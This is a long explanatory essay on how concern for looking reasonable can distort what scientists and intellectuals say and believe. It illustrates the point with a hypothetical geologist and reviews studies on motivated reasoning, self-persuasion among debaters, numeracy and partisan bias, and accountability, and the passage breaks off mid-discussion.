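# How the wish to appear reasonable can distort what intellectuals and scientists believe

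## What does it mean to say that wanting to appear reasonable distorts belief?

Scientists, scholars and public commentators depend on other people's trust. Nobody can rerun every experiment or reread every archive, so colleagues, editors, funders and the public decide whom to believe partly by judging whether a person seems careful, objective and well informed. A person's epistemic credibility is her standing with others as someone whose judgements on matters of fact deserve trust. Psychologists, economists, philosophers and sociologists of science have asked whether competition for this standing distorts what experts say and think. If an opinion can make a person look sound or like a crank regardless of whether it is true, then anyone who wants to look sound has a reason, unrelated to the evidence, to prefer the respectable opinion.

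### One result, four outcomes

Suppose decades of work have convinced geologists that a certain volcano last erupted a million years ago, but a geologist named Ana dates samples from one ash layer to 600,000 years ago. Either the volcano erupted later than anyone thought, or something is wrong with the samples, such as laboratory contamination or ash that blew in from elsewhere. Ana has checked, and she thinks a later eruption is the better explanation, but she knows that this will sound unreasonable to other geologists.

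She may write that contamination probably explains the young date while privately thinking that the eruption happened. She is then stating a view she does not hold, a practice social scientists call preference falsification.

She may instead come to believe that the samples were contaminated. She looks for faults in them much harder than she would have if the result had fitted, finds a cracked seal on a storage jar, and sincerely concludes that the date is worthless. Some philosophers call such a belief socially adaptive, meaning that its rewards come from how other people react to it.

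A third possibility is that she drops the question and spends the next five years on a different mountain. Everything she says and believes may match her evidence, but she does not collect the samples that would have settled the matter.

Or her colleagues never see what she found, because she leaves the ash layer out of her paper or a referee makes her take it out. The philosopher May (2021), in *Bias in Science*, cites a survey of more than 800 ecologists and evolutionary biologists in which 64% said they had omitted findings that were not statistically significant. In another survey he cites, of more than 2,000 psychologists, about half admitted to reporting only the studies that "worked". But these scientists may have had little fear of looking unsound. Prestigious journals prefer exciting results, and a wish to publish in them would be enough to explain the omissions.

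### Incentives, motives and distortion

A reputational incentive is a gain or loss in standing that comes from holding or stating a view, regardless of whether the view is true. Ana is pushed towards accuracy if her colleagues would think less of her for careless laboratory work, but a penalty for the figure of 600,000 years itself doesn't have that effect. These penalties are hard to distinguish in practice, because people who see a surprising result tend to infer that somebody was careless.

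A belief or report is distorted when it departs from what the person's evidence supports. Ana's insincere paragraph about contamination is a distorted report, and her conviction about the cracked jar is a distorted belief, unless the crack could have produced the young date. Abandoning the question is neither a distorted report nor a distorted belief. Colleagues who never hear of the ash layer may reason correctly from the evidence they have and still be wrong about the volcano, so a whole field can be wrong even if none of its members has a distorted belief.

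Motivated reasoning means gathering or weighing evidence in a way shaped by a goal other than accuracy. Psychologists usually contrast accuracy goals, the desire to be correct, with directional goals, the desire to reach a particular conclusion. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) point out in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* that a person can have both at once, each strong or weak. A directional goal doesn't always lead to an error. Ana might want the old date to be right, examine the jar for that reason, and discover a real fault that she would otherwise have missed. She can also publish a distorted report without any motivated reasoning, by lying.

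People who are reasoning towards a conclusion they want also want to appear rational, so they look for logical justifications based on some kind of evidence. Psychologists call this the illusion of objectivity. Hutmacher and colleagues count it among the limits on motivated reasoning, because someone who needs a presentable argument cannot believe just anything. But in Ana's case the wish to appear rational may itself be the directional goal, which would make the presentable conclusion the suspect one.

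People may not notice that the wish to appear reasonable is influencing them. In *Epistemic Virtue Signaling and the Double Bind of Testimonial Injustice*, the philosopher Saint-Croix (2025) describes acts by which people protect or improve their "epistemic reputation". She stresses that people may be unaware of this motive in themselves and that having it does not imply insincerity. A scientist can hold the accepted view for good reasons and still announce it partly to be seen holding it.

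### Looking reasonable, and looking loyal, original or kind

People want others to think well of them in many respects, and the pressures differ. The wish to look loyal motivates much political bias. In *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 2*, Kahan describes people who credit evidence selectively so that their beliefs about policy-relevant facts match their group's.

People can even approve of someone for ignoring evidence out of loyalty or kindness. In *Reconciling scientific and commonsense values to improve reasoning*, Cusimano and Lombrozo report an experiment about a newlywed man whose evidence pointed to a high chance of divorce. Most participants agreed that it did, yet they judged him more justified in believing that the chance was zero than in believing that it was 70%. Participants also agreed more strongly that he had sufficient evidence when he held the biased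 belief, so their moral approval of him as a husband was not fully separate from their judgment of his evidence.

The wish to look original pushes people away from the majority view. *Intellectual virtue signaling*, a philosophical article, argues that people who advertise supposed intellectual virtues for status give contrarian opinions undue prominence in public debate. Saint-Croix argues that people who want to look intellectually good generally repeat what their group already accepts, but that in a group that prizes iconoclasm, an unpopular view may serve them better. If Ana's department admired rebels, the same desire for respect could lead her to overrate her ash layer.

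To learn what people mean by "rational" and "reasonable," Grossmann, Eibach and colleagues (2020), in *Folk standards of sound judgment*, asked 239 online workers to list the first three traits they thought of for people who behave in each way. The workers described both kinds of people as thoughtful, calm and intelligent, and attributed levelheadedness and objectivity to both about equally. They also associated rational people with logic, analytical skill and suppressed emotion, and reasonable people with honesty, kindness, fairness and sensitivity to others. In a second survey, respondents expected a rational person to search all the options for the best one and a reasonable person to settle for an acceptable one.

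Participants drew the same distinction in economic games. When one player could share $10 with a stranger, they expected a reasonable person to give more than a rational person would. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does, 303 of 387 participants expected a reasonable person to cooperate, compared with 190 for a rational person. But participants also thought it reasonable, though not kind, for a player who had cooperated and been betrayed to retaliate in the next round.

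A follow-up, *The reasonable, the rational, and the good*, drew on 2,130 people in Western samples and 697 in China. Participants preferred rational judgement for roles with well-defined tasks and reasonable judgement for roles with ill-defined ones. Interpreting one anomalous ash layer seems more like an ill-defined task, so a scientist who insists that all her colleagues are mistaken might still be considered rational but no longer reasonable. This is a guess, because most of the experiments by Grossmann and colleagues concerned how to treat other people, and they did not ask what a reasonable person believes about a disputed fact. In their Pakistani samples, the more educated participants drew a weaker contrast between the two words, so academics may also distinguish them less sharply.

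Research on the legal use of "reasonable" suggests that its meaning also depends on what other people ordinarily do. In *The Nature of Reasonableness*, Tobia, Hannikainen and colleagues (2025) asked each of 2,351 people in ten countries to estimate either the average, the ideal or the legally reasonable amount of 33 things, from hours of television a day to weeks of waiting before a criminal trial. In Germany, the median estimates for the trial delay were 20 weeks for the average, 4 for the ideal and 6 for the reasonable amount. In nine of the countries, the reasonable amount fell between the other two, or equalled one of them, for at least 85% of the questions. In India it did so for only 30%, no better than chance.

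Tobia and colleagues also describe an experiment by the legal scholar Christopher Jaeger, who told some participants that 10% of people in a defendant's position would have taken a precaution and told others 90%. The figure affected their verdicts on negligence, but whether the precaution was worth its cost did not. These findings concern conduct and quantities. If people judge opinions in a similar way, what counts as a reasonable opinion will shift towards whatever their colleagues believe.

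### When agreement is the right response

Ana's total evidence may favour the old date, contrary to what the story has assumed so far. Suppose that earlier work makes the old date 99 times as probable as the later one, and that her result is ten times as likely if the later eruption happened as it is if the samples are somehow misleading. Dividing 99 by ten gives odds of 9.9 to 1 for the old date, a probability of about 91%. Ana would then be making a mistake if she trusted her samples over her field, because siding with her colleagues is the correct response to everything she knows.

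This is rational deference, which means treating other people's judgement as evidence because they have probably seen things one has not. Laypeople rely on it constantly, and *Intellectual Virtue Signaling and (Non)Expert Credibility* argues that it is often their best strategy on complex matters, although displays of intellectual virtue are a poor guide to who the experts are. Specialists are also laypeople on most subjects; Ana, for example, has never measured a decay rate and takes hers from physicists.

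Conformity is agreeing with others for the sake of agreeing. It can look exactly like deference from outside, since the deferential Ana and the conformist Ana both say that the old date is probably right. But if they learned that their colleagues had all copied the million-year figure from one old paper, the deferential Ana would immediately become less confident in it, while the conformist would keep repeating it for as long as her colleagues did. So the fact that experts agree, or that a newcomer soon adopts the local opinion, does not show whether anyone's beliefs are distorted.

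The same arithmetic shows why withholding evidence is harmful. If two more laboratories independently obtain results as strong as Ana's, the odds in favor of the old date fall from 99 to 1 to about 1 to 10, and the later eruption becomes about 91% probable. Each of the three geologists, looking only at her own samples, would be right to keep believing the old date. But if none of them publishes, nobody can combine the results and learn that the old date is probably wrong. A scientist can defer to the consensus in what she believes and still publish a result that conflicts with it, and a community that wants to correct its errors needs its members to do both.

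### Social causes and false beliefs

If a historian shows that geologists cling to an old date because their careers rest on it, the date may still be right. Boudry and Pigliucci, in *Vindicating Science*, trace the habit of inferring error from social causes to a common intuition that true beliefs need no explanation and only foolish ones have social causes. The philosopher Larry Laudan turned something like this intuition into a rule that sociology may explain a belief only where the belief's rational merits cannot. Boudry and Pigliucci reply that all beliefs have causal histories in which social factors play a part. Most people who know that dolphins are mammals, for example, heard it from somebody. Charles Darwin recruited allies and negotiated with critics, which helped his theory win as quickly as it did, but it is still true that species share ancestors. Boudry and Pigliucci add that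 even vanity and spite can produce good work when rivals enforce the rules.

They make one important concession, that something would be seriously wrong if a theory "carried the day for purely sociological reasons". The historian's discovery doesn't change the volcano's age, but it does affect how much the geologists' agreement counts as evidence. If their reasons were purely sociological, so that they would have endorsed the old date whatever the rocks showed, their endorsement carries no information about the rocks, and Ana's starting odds of 99 to 1 were too high. That is a reason to re-examine the samples, but not to favor 600,000 years over any other figure.

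### What would count as evidence of distortion

The most direct way to detect a distortion would be to compare a belief with what the evidence supports. Hahn and Harris (2014), in *What Does It Mean to be Biased*, therefore stress the importance of optimal models, which specify what an ideal reasoner would conclude. Such a model is seldom available in live scientific disputes, because the participants disagree about what the evidence supports.

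Showing that someone had a motive to believe something does not show that the motive caused the belief. In Discover Magazine's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, Kahan warns that claims about motivated thinking become circular when the only evidence that someone believed a thing because it was useful is that it was useful. Desires are also hard to separate from prior beliefs, a problem psychologists call observational equivalence. People tend to want what they already believe, so someone who judges an unwelcome result harshly may simply have good reason to expect it to be wrong. Hutmacher and colleagues describe an attempt to separate the two, in which participants first recorded whether they thought a policy worked and whether they supported it. They then rated the methods of a fictitious study, some knowing its results and some not. Prior beliefs and desires each contributed to the bias.

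A more convenient test for the influence of reputation is to hold the evidence fixed, change the audience, and see whether the belief or report changes. One could give two groups of geologists Ana's data, tell one group that a committee reluctant to give up the old date will read their assessments, and promise the other group anonymity. If the groups' average answers differ by more than would be expected by chance, they cannot both match what the data support. Both groups should know equally well what the experts think, because learning that eminent people favour the old date is itself evidence about the volcano. The groups should differ only in who will read their answers.

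A difference between the groups would not show which group's beliefs were distorted. Geologists who expect critical readers may check the data more carefully and end up closer to the truth, and testing this requires a question with a known answer. A difference would also not show whether the first group had changed what they believed or only what they said. Asking them again in private, and paying them for accuracy, would expose most insincere reports but would not detect a belief that had really changed. Finding no difference would not rule out distortion either, since a researcher who has spent twenty years anticipating her colleagues' objections may keep doing so in private.

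Abandoned questions and hidden evidence don't show up in stated opinions, so finding them requires comparing the studies scientists begin with the results they publish. May describes one such comparison by Kaplan and Irvin, who examined mostly publicly funded clinical trials of heart disease treatments. Before 2000, investigators could measure many outcomes and choose which to report, and 57% of the trials reported an effect. After 2000, they had to register their plans in advance, and the figure fell to 8%. The treatments being tested may also have changed, so the registration rule may not explain the whole drop.

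## Can concern for reputation change what a person privately believes?

Ana may know she is misleading her colleagues when she tells them that contamination explains her young date. The philosopher Daniel Williams thinks social pressure can also change what a person in her position believes. In *Socially adaptive belief*, he argues that people sometimes form beliefs based on how they unconsciously expect others to react, and that others often reward them for unfounded beliefs and punish them for reasonable ones.

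### How a belief can pay

In Cardiff University's *The Social Roots of Irrationality* (2022), a short summary of his work, Williams begins with the philosopher Frank Ramsey's idea that beliefs are maps by which people steer, so a false one is normally a handicap. But people also depend on the impression they make, and others judge them by their beliefs. This gives a person an incentive to hold the belief that makes the best impression, even when the evidence supports a different one. On Williams's account, the reactions she expects influence which evidence she looks for and how hard she tests it, so she comes to hold that belief without deciding to. Since she has real reasons for it, she thinks the evidence led her there.

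Williams distinguishes beliefs that people benefit from spreading, such as a high opinion of their own abilities, from beliefs that signal their traits and loyalties, including their willingness to conform to local norms. If Ana came to believe in the contamination, her belief would signal that she is a sound geologist who doesn't get carried away. If she had built her career on a theory of late eruptions, her faith in it would be more like a belief she benefits from spreading.

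An older tradition explains self-deception by its effects on the believer's own feelings, such as protecting her self-image or making her feel certain. The two explanations can lead to opposite predictions. Ana would probably enjoy having discovered an eruption, so we would expect her to overrate her ash layer if people believe what comforts them, but to underrate it if they believe what their colleagues will respect.

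The philosopher Hrishikesh Joshi, in *Debunking Creedal Beliefs*, gives three conditions under which socially adaptive beliefs are likely: being wrong does the individual almost no harm, other people scrutinise the belief closely, and the evidence is too complex to check easily. His example is Susan, a voter who thinks human-caused climate change is a myth. If governments act on that view, the damage will be enormous. But Susan's own opinion has almost no effect on what governments do, and nearly eight billion people share whatever harm it causes. Her friends, however, may drop her if she changes her mind. She would have much better reason to be accurate about the price of a car or where it is safe to walk at night.

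Joshi accepts that there are limits to what people can make themselves believe. Most could not come to believe that the earth is flat, even for a billion dollars, because they would find no presentable argument for it.

Academic research meets Joshi's conditions to varying degrees. Ana's colleagues scrutinise her opinions, and few people can check the date of an ash layer. A mistake about the volcano's history is unlikely to hurt her directly, but it could hurt her reputation if another team drills the same site next year. How much an error harms a scientist therefore depends largely on how soon others are likely to expose it. When an error may never be exposed, as with claims about a one-off historical event or forecasts for the next century, the respectable opinion is a safer choice.

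### Why believe it and not just say it?

Ana's colleagues can't read her mind, so she could get the same rewards by lying about what she believes. Joshi replies that actually believing the approved opinion would spare her the problems that come with lying. Other people are fairly good at telling whether someone means what she says, and private beliefs tend to show in behavior. It is also uncomfortable to say one thing and think another, and tiring to keep track of who is listening.

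The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people deceive themselves because it helps them deceive others, and he and the psychologist William von Hippel set out the case at length in 2011. In their account, someone who sincerely overrates her own work has no lie to hide, so she doesn't give herself away with nervous habits. The economists van der Weele and Schwardmann note in *Show me someone without an ego, and I’ll show you a loser* that von Hippel and Trivers admitted at the time that nobody had examined whether people deceive themselves more when they are trying to deceive others.

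The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber published a rival account in the same year. They argue that human reasoning is adapted to producing arguments that persuade other people. On this view, people who try to persuade others also persuade themselves as a by-product, as the same two economists explain in a post on the blog Imperfect Cognitions. Mercier and Sperber also hold that people use reasoning to justify what they already believe and do, which is close to what a scientist does when she prepares for hostile questions.

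Suppose Ana has written a paragraph blaming contamination and now believes it. Trivers would say she believes it because sincerity will make her more convincing at the next conference. Mercier and Sperber would say she spent an afternoon thinking only of ways ash samples go wrong, not of ways they go right, and then judged the question by the arguments she had in her head. Both explanations could be true. Trivers's implies that sincere believers should be more persuasive than people who are pretending, while Mercier and Sperber's implies that people should change their minds most when their search for arguments has been most one-sided.

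### Paying people to seem clever

For *Deception and Self-Deception* (2019), Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele gave 288 people in Munich an intelligence test of pattern puzzles. They then told half, the contestants, that they could earn €15 later by convincing other participants, who would play employers, that they had done well. The control group was not told this. Everyone had already finished the test, so the news could not affect anyone's score or give anyone a reason to change their view of how they had done.

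Each participant then privately stated the probability of having scored in the top two of an anonymous group of four. Participants could win €3 for this answer, under a rule that gave them the best chance of winning if they reported what they really thought. Half of the participants were in the top two of their groups, so accurate answers would have averaged 50%. The control group averaged 57.8% and the contestants 62.0%.

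That difference of 4.2 percentage points was only just statistically significant, and it would not have been significant without one control participant who gave a probability of 5%. A second experiment with 400 people produced a larger and clearer difference, 60.8% against 54.4%. Together the experiments are fairly good evidence that expecting to have to impress someone raises private confidence, by about 0.3 standard deviations.

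To test whether confidence helps people persuade others, Schwardmann and van der Weele showed each contestant a coloured ball that indicated, correctly three times out of four, whether the contestant was in the top two. By chance, this made some people more confident than others with similar scores. Each contestant then met an employer face to face and said one sentence, stating a probability of being in the top two. The employers could win money by judging correctly who had done well. They rated a contestant's chances about 0.32 percentage points higher for each extra percentage point of private confidence. This was partly because confident contestants stated higher probabilities. But confidence still helped when the analysis took the stated probability into account, so the employers seem to have responded to the contestants' manner too.

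These results support both halves of Trivers's theory, although to test the second half the experimenters raised confidence with coloured balls rather than by giving people a reason to deceive themselves. If confidence from self-deception works equally well, the 4 to 6 points that contestants added to their own confidence would have improved their ratings by only 1 or 2 points. The experimenters also trained some employers to spot lies, which should have made sincerity more valuable. But very few contestants in those sessions happened to see a misleading ball, so the comparison was uninformative.

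Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) tested the same theory with a similar design. Their participants also overestimated their performance more often when they expected to have to persuade someone, and those who became more confident were more persuasive. When participants could choose what information to receive about their performance, their choices brought them more good news. Williams's hypothesis requires this kind of biased search. The overall effect on belief was smaller, however, at about 0.11 standard deviations.

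### Debaters who draw their side by lot

People who flatter themselves about a puzzle test do not necessarily misjudge facts about the world. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied beliefs about such facts at four international debating competitions. The organisers announce a motion and assign each team at random to propose or oppose it. The teams have 15 minutes to prepare and may not look anything up. The 473 debaters, from 58 countries, answered questions just before they spoke and again after an hour of debate.

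One motion was that the house regrets the EU's introduction of freedom of movement. Debaters estimated the probability that more than 35% of British respondents to a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages for their country in the Schengen area, Europe's zone without border checks. A result above 35% would support the proposers. Debaters also estimated how likely their side was to win most of the debates on the same motion in other rooms, so their opinion of their own skill did not affect the answer. They then divided up to €10 between a neutral charity and one whose cause matched a side of the motion.

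Before the debate, proposers rated factual claims that favoured the proposition as about 7 percentage points more likely to be true than opposers did. They were also about 6 points more confident that the proposition would win in other debates. Adjudicators, who had no side, gave answers in between on the same factual questions, and Schwardmann and colleagues conclude that both sides had shifted equally. The average debater had therefore moved only 3 or 4 points from neutral. The two sides' charity donations barely differed before the debate, but a small gap appeared afterwards.

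Hearing the other side did not bring the debaters' views closer together. After the debate, the gaps were about 5 points for facts and 8 for confidence, and neither had changed by more than chance could explain. The debaters had listened, since they could list more arguments for the opposing side than before. About 80% of the post-debate gap in factual beliefs remained the next day, after at least one unrelated debate.

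The effect averaged 0.18 standard deviations across the three measures, about a fifth of the average in seven earlier experiments. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that laboratory researchers may have picked unusually divisive topics, and that journals may have favored striking results. The smaller figure is probably the better guide to what happens outside a laboratory. The gap on factual questions was about 10 points among less experienced debaters and 4 among more experienced ones, but the experienced debaters overrated the strength of their side as much as anyone.

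At the two online tournaments, the experimenters set the prize for accuracy at either €5 or €50. The gap in factual beliefs was about the same for both prizes. The gap in confidence fell from about 9 points to 5, but this difference was too imprecise to count as evidence of an effect. The estimate for factual beliefs was also imprecise, so the larger prize could have halved that gap without the experiment detecting it.

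A tenfold increase also sounds more impressive than it was, because the payment rule punished small errors very lightly. It set a debater's chance of winning the prize at

1 − (R − r)²,

where r is the probability she states and R is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 50% and she says 54%. Her chance of winning falls on average by 0.04², or 0.16 percentage points, which is worth less than a cent when the prize is €5 and 8 cents when it is €50. Such incentives give people a reason to answer honestly, but hardly any reason to think again. The debaters' errors were always cheap, as in Joshi's first condition, so the experiment can't show whether people would persuade themselves as readily if mistakes were expensive.

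Both evolutionary theories received some support. On average, debaters thought of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. As Mercier and Sperber would expect, this imbalance accounted for part of the shift in a statistical analysis, 44% for confidence but only 14% for factual beliefs. Debaters who already agreed with their assigned side scored slightly higher, as Trivers would expect, but Schwardmann and colleagues call this evidence only indicative. The adjudicators, most of them experienced debaters, predicted that speakers would persuade themselves, and their estimate of the shift in confidence was nearly right, so people in this community have the bias even though they know about it.

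### The Bayesian objection

Most research on motivated reasoning compares people who already disagree, usually about politics, rather than assigning them a side, and many of its results may not involve motives at all. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, criticise two common designs. In one, researchers vary only a study's conclusion and see whether people rate its methods more highly when they like the result. In the other, they vary which party endorses a policy. Tappin and colleagues object that both manipulations also change how well the new information fits what people already think, which is the problem of observational equivalence again.

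In the first design, a reader with no preferences can reason correctly and still look biased. Suppose she is 90% sure that a policy works. She reads a study that is equally likely to be sound or worthless, where a sound study gets the right answer nine times in ten and a worthless one gets it half the time. If the study finds that the policy works, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, raises her confidence that the study is sound from 50% to 62%. If it finds that the policy fails, her confidence drops from 50% to 26%, even though the study's methods are the same.

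Her 90% may itself have come from wishful thinking, but an experiment that begins after she has formed the opinion can't show that.

### Are clever people more biased?

The legal scholar Dan Kahan uses the term "identity-protective cognition" for crediting evidence selectively to keep one's standing in a group. He and his colleagues made the much-cited claim that people who are good with numbers do this more, because they are better at explaining away figures they dislike. If true, this would be especially worrying for scientists.

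Their main evidence came from a puzzle. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* gives a version in which crime rose in 223 cities with gun control and fell in 75, while it rose in 107 cities without gun control and fell in 21. Many people see that 223 is larger than 107 and conclude that gun control increases crime. But crime rose in 75% of the cities with gun control and 84% of those without, so the figures support gun control. In the study by Kahan and his colleagues, numerate people were more likely to interpret such tables correctly when the answer suited their politics, but did no better than anyone else when it did not.

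Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, repeated the test with 2,355 Americans and five political topics. Kahan had argued that earlier replications failed because their samples did not represent the American public, so Stagnaro and colleagues checked with one of the original researchers that their panel would meet this objection. Numerate people did better on the tables, and their advantage was the same whether or not they liked the answer. On gun control, the original topic, people with below-average numeracy seemed more affected by their politics than more numerate people did, though this difference could have been chance. Of the earlier independent teams the paper lists, one reproduced Kahan's result, six did not and three had mixed results.

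In *Motivated reasoning about climate change*, more numerate people were also more even-handed in judging two fictitious studies, although the test of whether numeracy affected the direction of their bias was inconclusive. The evidence is now mostly against the idea that skill with numbers makes people more biased, but it doesn't show that skill makes them immune to bias. Across all five topics in Stagnaro and colleagues' study, participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read a table correctly when it agreed with their politics, and the gap was still 8.1 points after adjusting for what they already believed about the policy.

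That remaining gap suggests a motive, but the Bayesian objection still has some force. A question or two about someone's prior beliefs can't capture everything she knows, and the researchers could not assign political identities at random. A person who is sure that gun control works may also stop calculating once she gets the answer she expected, which is careless but needn't involve a wish to be loyal.

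### Experiments that avoid the objection

The debating experiments largely avoid this objection. Debaters were randomly assigned a side, so the two groups started with the same beliefs on average, and the assignment gave them no evidence about whether a motion was true. Schwardmann and colleagues mention a related worry, that people asked to defend a view in a laboratory may assume the experimenter picked it because it is correct, but debaters have no reason to assume this. Only 19% of the debaters guessed roughly what the researchers were testing, and excluding those who did so did not weaken the result. The overconfidence experiments also avoid the objection, since learning that they could earn €15 gave participants no information about how well they had done on a puzzle test.

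Random assignment does not rule out a simpler mistake. Debaters naturally think of arguments for their own side, and they may then forget that they looked only for those. Their search was motivated, but their failure to correct for it may have been an oversight. The difference hardly matters to Ana's colleagues, because her opinion about the ash would be wrong either way.

The political scientist Andrew Little and the economist Salvatore Nunnari avoided the objection in another way. An ideal Bayesian who receives the same facts in a different order should end up with the same belief, so in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (2025) they varied when people acquired a motive. They showed 1,500 Democrats and Republicans real ballot proposals that had supporters and opponents in both parties. Some participants learned which party's politicians backed a proposal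 before they read a reason for or against it, and others learned this afterwards.

Participants rated reasons they agreed with about 10 points higher on a 100-point scale than reasons they disagreed with, and endorsements from their own party strongly influenced them. Older studies often treated such results as signs of motivated reasoning. But the order in which participants saw the endorsements and the reasons made no difference, and it should have mattered if party loyalty had biased their reading.

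In a second experiment, Little and Nunnari removed the parties and randomly assigned people to argue for or against a proposal. Among people who learned their side only after reading the information, those who argued for the proposal were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for it than those who argued against it. Among people who knew their side before reading, the difference was nearly 12%. So writing an argument seems to affect what people believe, and knowing which side they will argue as they read the evidence seems to add to the effect. The order in which people learn their side and read the information can influence them for other reasons, such as what they happen to remember, but then it should probably have mattered in the first experiment too.

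Little and Nunnari conclude that arguing may matter more than partisanship. But the economist Michael Thaler found a partisan bias in *The Fake News Effect* (2020). He asked people for their best guess about a political fact, chosen so that they thought the truth was equally likely to be above or below it. A source that might be reliable or false then told them whether the truth was above or below their guess. Both messages should therefore have been equally believable to them, but they trusted the source more when its message favoured their party. The two results may differ because proposals with backers in both parties stir weaker feelings than Thaler's questions. He also found that precise information would have brought people's beliefs closer together despite their bias.

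People may differ in how open they are to such influence. Qiao (2026), in *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs*, gave participants competing explanations of the same observations and sometimes offered them a higher payoff if one state of the world turned out to be real. Most participants weighed all the explanations, roughly as Bayes' rule requires, and the payoff hardly affected their beliefs. A large minority picked whichever explanation fitted best and ignored the others, and the payoff raised their belief in the profitable state by about 8 percentage points. The incentive was money, not reputation, but a geologist who decides that her samples were contaminated and then gives no weight to a late eruption is reasoning more like the minority.

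### How far do debaters resemble scientists?

Like academics, debaters tend to be analytically able people who compete for status in a small community whose experienced members judge them. But the debaters in these tournaments were 21 or 22 years old on average, and they argued about topics they had no time to study. Adjudicators rewarded persuasiveness, so a debater could win with a false claim. A scientist who does that may be refuted by someone with better samples. Schwardmann and colleagues say their results may not extend to people who are trying to reach agreement.

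Science could also make self-persuasion worse. A debater defends a side for an hour, but a scientist may defend the same theory for thirty years and choose her projects, collaborators and students partly because of it. She also knows what she will have to argue before she looks at new data, and Little and Nunnari found the larger effect under that condition.

The biggest difference is that debaters gain respect by arguing well for whichever side they draw, and neither side makes them look like cranks. None of these experiments made one answer look more reasonable than another and then measured private belief. Experiments in which people expect to justify their judgements to an audience come closer. The debating results do suggest how insincere speech could lead to sincere belief. Ana might write her paragraph about contamination only to satisfy a referee, then think of three more ways the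 contamination could have happened, and half believe in it by the end of the week. If she is like the average debater, her belief would shift by 3 or 4 percentage points, which would rarely change her mind unless she was already close to undecided.

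## Does expecting to be judged make people more accurate or more conventional?

Debaters know which side they have to argue, but a scientist with a surprising result may not know what the person who asks her to defend it thinks. Psychologists use the term "accountability" for the expectation of having to justify a judgement. They study it by varying the audience, as in the test proposed earlier with Ana's data.

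### Four audiences

For *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (1989), Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger asked 325 people about affirmative action quotas, the death penalty, a freeze on nuclear weapons and tuition at the University of California. They promised some participants anonymity and told the rest to expect a recorded conversation in which they would have to justify their opinions to another participant. This partner was a consistent liberal, a consistent conservative, or someone whose opinions they didn't know.

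Participants rated each policy on scales such as "foolish" to "wise", knowing that any partner would see the ratings. They also had five minutes to write down their thoughts, which the experimenters promised to keep confidential. Some wrote before rating the policies and others afterwards.

Trained coders scored the written thoughts for complexity. Someone who simply called the death penalty barbaric scored 1, while someone who thought some crimes deserved it but worried about executing the innocent scored 3. Higher scores required connecting such considerations. In the averages below, complexity scores and ratings both run from 1 to 7, and higher ratings are more liberal.

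| Expected audience | Complexity, thoughts written first | Complexity, ratings given first | Rating, thoughts written first | Rating, ratings given first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

People wrote the most complex thoughts when they expected to talk with a partner whose opinions they didn't know and had not yet committed themselves to a view. They seem to have been anticipating objections, which Tetlock calls pre-emptive self-criticism. People who expected a conversation but had already rated the policies wrote simpler thoughts than the anonymous participants did. Tetlock and colleagues call this defensive bolstering. Rating the policies first did not simplify the thoughts of the anonymous participants, who would never have to defend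 their opinions.

People who knew their partner's politics moved their ratings towards the partner's views only if they had first written down their thoughts. The shift was about 0.7 points for a liberal partner and 0.4 for a conservative one. Participants seem to have reasoned their way to the agreeable opinion, whereas Tetlock and colleagues had expected them to adopt it almost automatically, to save the effort of thinking.

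Their confidential notes also shifted. People expecting to talk to a liberal listed an average of 0.49 conservative thoughts per issue, compared with 0.78 among anonymous participants. The notes statistically accounted for part of the change in ratings, and the rest may have been politeness. Even the notes are weak evidence that anyone's beliefs changed, because a person preparing to talk to a liberal will naturally jot down what liberals tend to say. Socially anxious participants were no more likely than others to move towards their partner's views, although one might expect them to be if the wish for approval were responsible.

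### When thinking harder helps

Complex thoughts about the death penalty aren't necessarily more accurate, so other experiments have used tasks in which researchers can identify mistakes. In *Accountability*, Tetlock describes one about a murder trial, which tested people's tendency to give too much weight to the evidence they hear first. Participants showed less of this bias if they were told before seeing the evidence that they would have to justify their judgement. Telling them afterwards didn't help, presumably because they had already interpreted the later evidence in light of the earlier.

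Tetlock and Mellers review such findings for intelligence agencies in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*. In some experiments, accountability made people take contrary evidence more seriously and improved their calibration, so that events they called 70% likely happened closer to 70% of the time. In others, it made them more easily distracted by nearly irrelevant details and more receptive to plausible but bad arguments. People who expect to be questioned may want to have considered everything, including facts that deserve no weight.

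Accountability can also make it harder to abandon a mistake. Tetlock and colleagues cite an experiment by Fox and Staw in which decision makers were most likely to put more resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they answered to a sceptical board. A junior researcher whose best-known finding is in doubt is in much the same position.

*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed this literature and found the same three responses. People tend to agree with an audience whose views they know, criticise their own reasoning when they don't know its views, and defend themselves when they have already taken a position. Self-criticism is most likely when people learn about the audience before forming an opinion, and when the audience is well informed, wants accuracy, cares how they reasoned and has a legitimate reason to ask. These conditions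 are demanding, and Tetlock told *The Atlantic* that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement.

Professional experience does not remove the temptation to please. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting with staff from several advertising agencies. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasise information acceptable to the people they answered to, even when it was not the most accurate.

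### The safety of the middle

A person who doesn't know what her audience thinks can't agree with it, but she can look for an answer that nobody will strongly object to. Simonson's *Choice Based on Reasons* (1989) proposed that people often choose the middle option for this reason. He asked 372 students to choose between products that differed in two respects, such as price and quality.

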